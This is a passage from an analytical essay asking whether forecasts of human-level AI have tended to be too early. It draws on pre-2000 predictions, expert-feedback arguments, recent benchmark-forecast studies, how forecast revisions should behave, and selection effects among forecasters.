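The share of forecast dates that have already passed does, however, set a minimum for the share of forecasts that were too early. Once more than half of a group's dates have passed, its median forecast was too early, whatever happens next. In AI Impacts' collection, the median date among predictions made before 2000 was 2025, so at least half of those forecasts were early. But there are only 18 of them, and the median date differed sharply between types of forecaster. It was 1988 for the seven AI researchers, mostly from the field's first decades, and 2031 for the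 eight futurists.

In this small sample, only the AI researchers' pre-2000 predictions were clearly too early. The futurists' typical date is still about five years away. AI Impacts' method may make the futurists look slightly more accurate than they were, since it records the date by which a person implied that AI was more likely than not, and someone who says "certainly by 2050" may privately expect it in 2030. Eight people are also too few to represent a movement that included Clemmensen and Yudkowsky.

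Forecasts with stated probabilities are easier to judge. If someone gives a 90 percent chance of a singularity by 2020, a critic can score the forecast in 2020 whether or not one has happened. But even a fair scoring of 90 percent forecasts in 2026 would cover only forecasters who chose early dates and leave out everyone who chose 2100.

### Tests that needn't wait

Armstrong and Sotala thought that nobody should expect experts to be good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. AI forecasters face this problem only once and may die before they learn the answer. It also matters whether the remaining work is mostly routine effort, which managers can estimate fairly well, or depends on ideas that nobody has had. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example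 of the second kind. It is a famous problem in mathematics that had been open since the nineteenth century, and in 2012 no one could sensibly have said when a proof would come.

This lack of feedback would explain why forecasts are so scattered and why people are too sure of them, but it wouldn't make the forecasts early rather than late. Forecasts of smaller, nearer steps may be better evidence, because they provide feedback that forecasts of the final date cannot.

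If transhumanist habits of thought make people expect everything too soon, the bias should appear in those smaller forecasts too. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019 fit this pattern, since his misses were mostly too optimistic, but today's forecasters mostly don't show the bias. The 421 people in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* included many with short timelines, and their benchmark forecasts were either close or too low, with one exception. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier study in which specialists and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics problems, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Recent forecasts have tended to put progress too late, especially forecasts by people outside the movement.

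Revisions to forecasts offer another test for bias. Forecasters who use their evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise a date, because if they could, they should already have revised it. Even so, some postponement is reasonable. Suppose that in 2020 someone thinks AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2020 and 2040, so their average date is 2030. If it hasn't arrived by 2025, the remaining dates run from 2025 to 2040 and average mid-2032. This unbiased forecaster has postponed the date by two and a half years in five, while someone who always says "ten years away" would have postponed it by five.

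*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* describes how a number of well-known forecasters, tracked by the forecasting company FutureSearch, changed their dates for AGI. They generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 they generally moved them later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. These changes don't match the steady retreat that critics of the movement describe. But the forecasters mostly moved together, so they were probably reacting to the same few releases and perhaps to one another. A dozen such people may therefore provide little more evidence than two or three.

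The best test of selection would randomly choose people with no strong views about AI, pay them to study it for several months, and compare their dates with those of people who chose the field themselves. The 2022 tournament came fairly close, because the superforecasters had not chosen AI as their field. They gave later dates than the experts, as we would expect if selection had an effect. Since then, though, superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than the specialists have, so they are a poor standard for judging how wrong the specialists' dates are.
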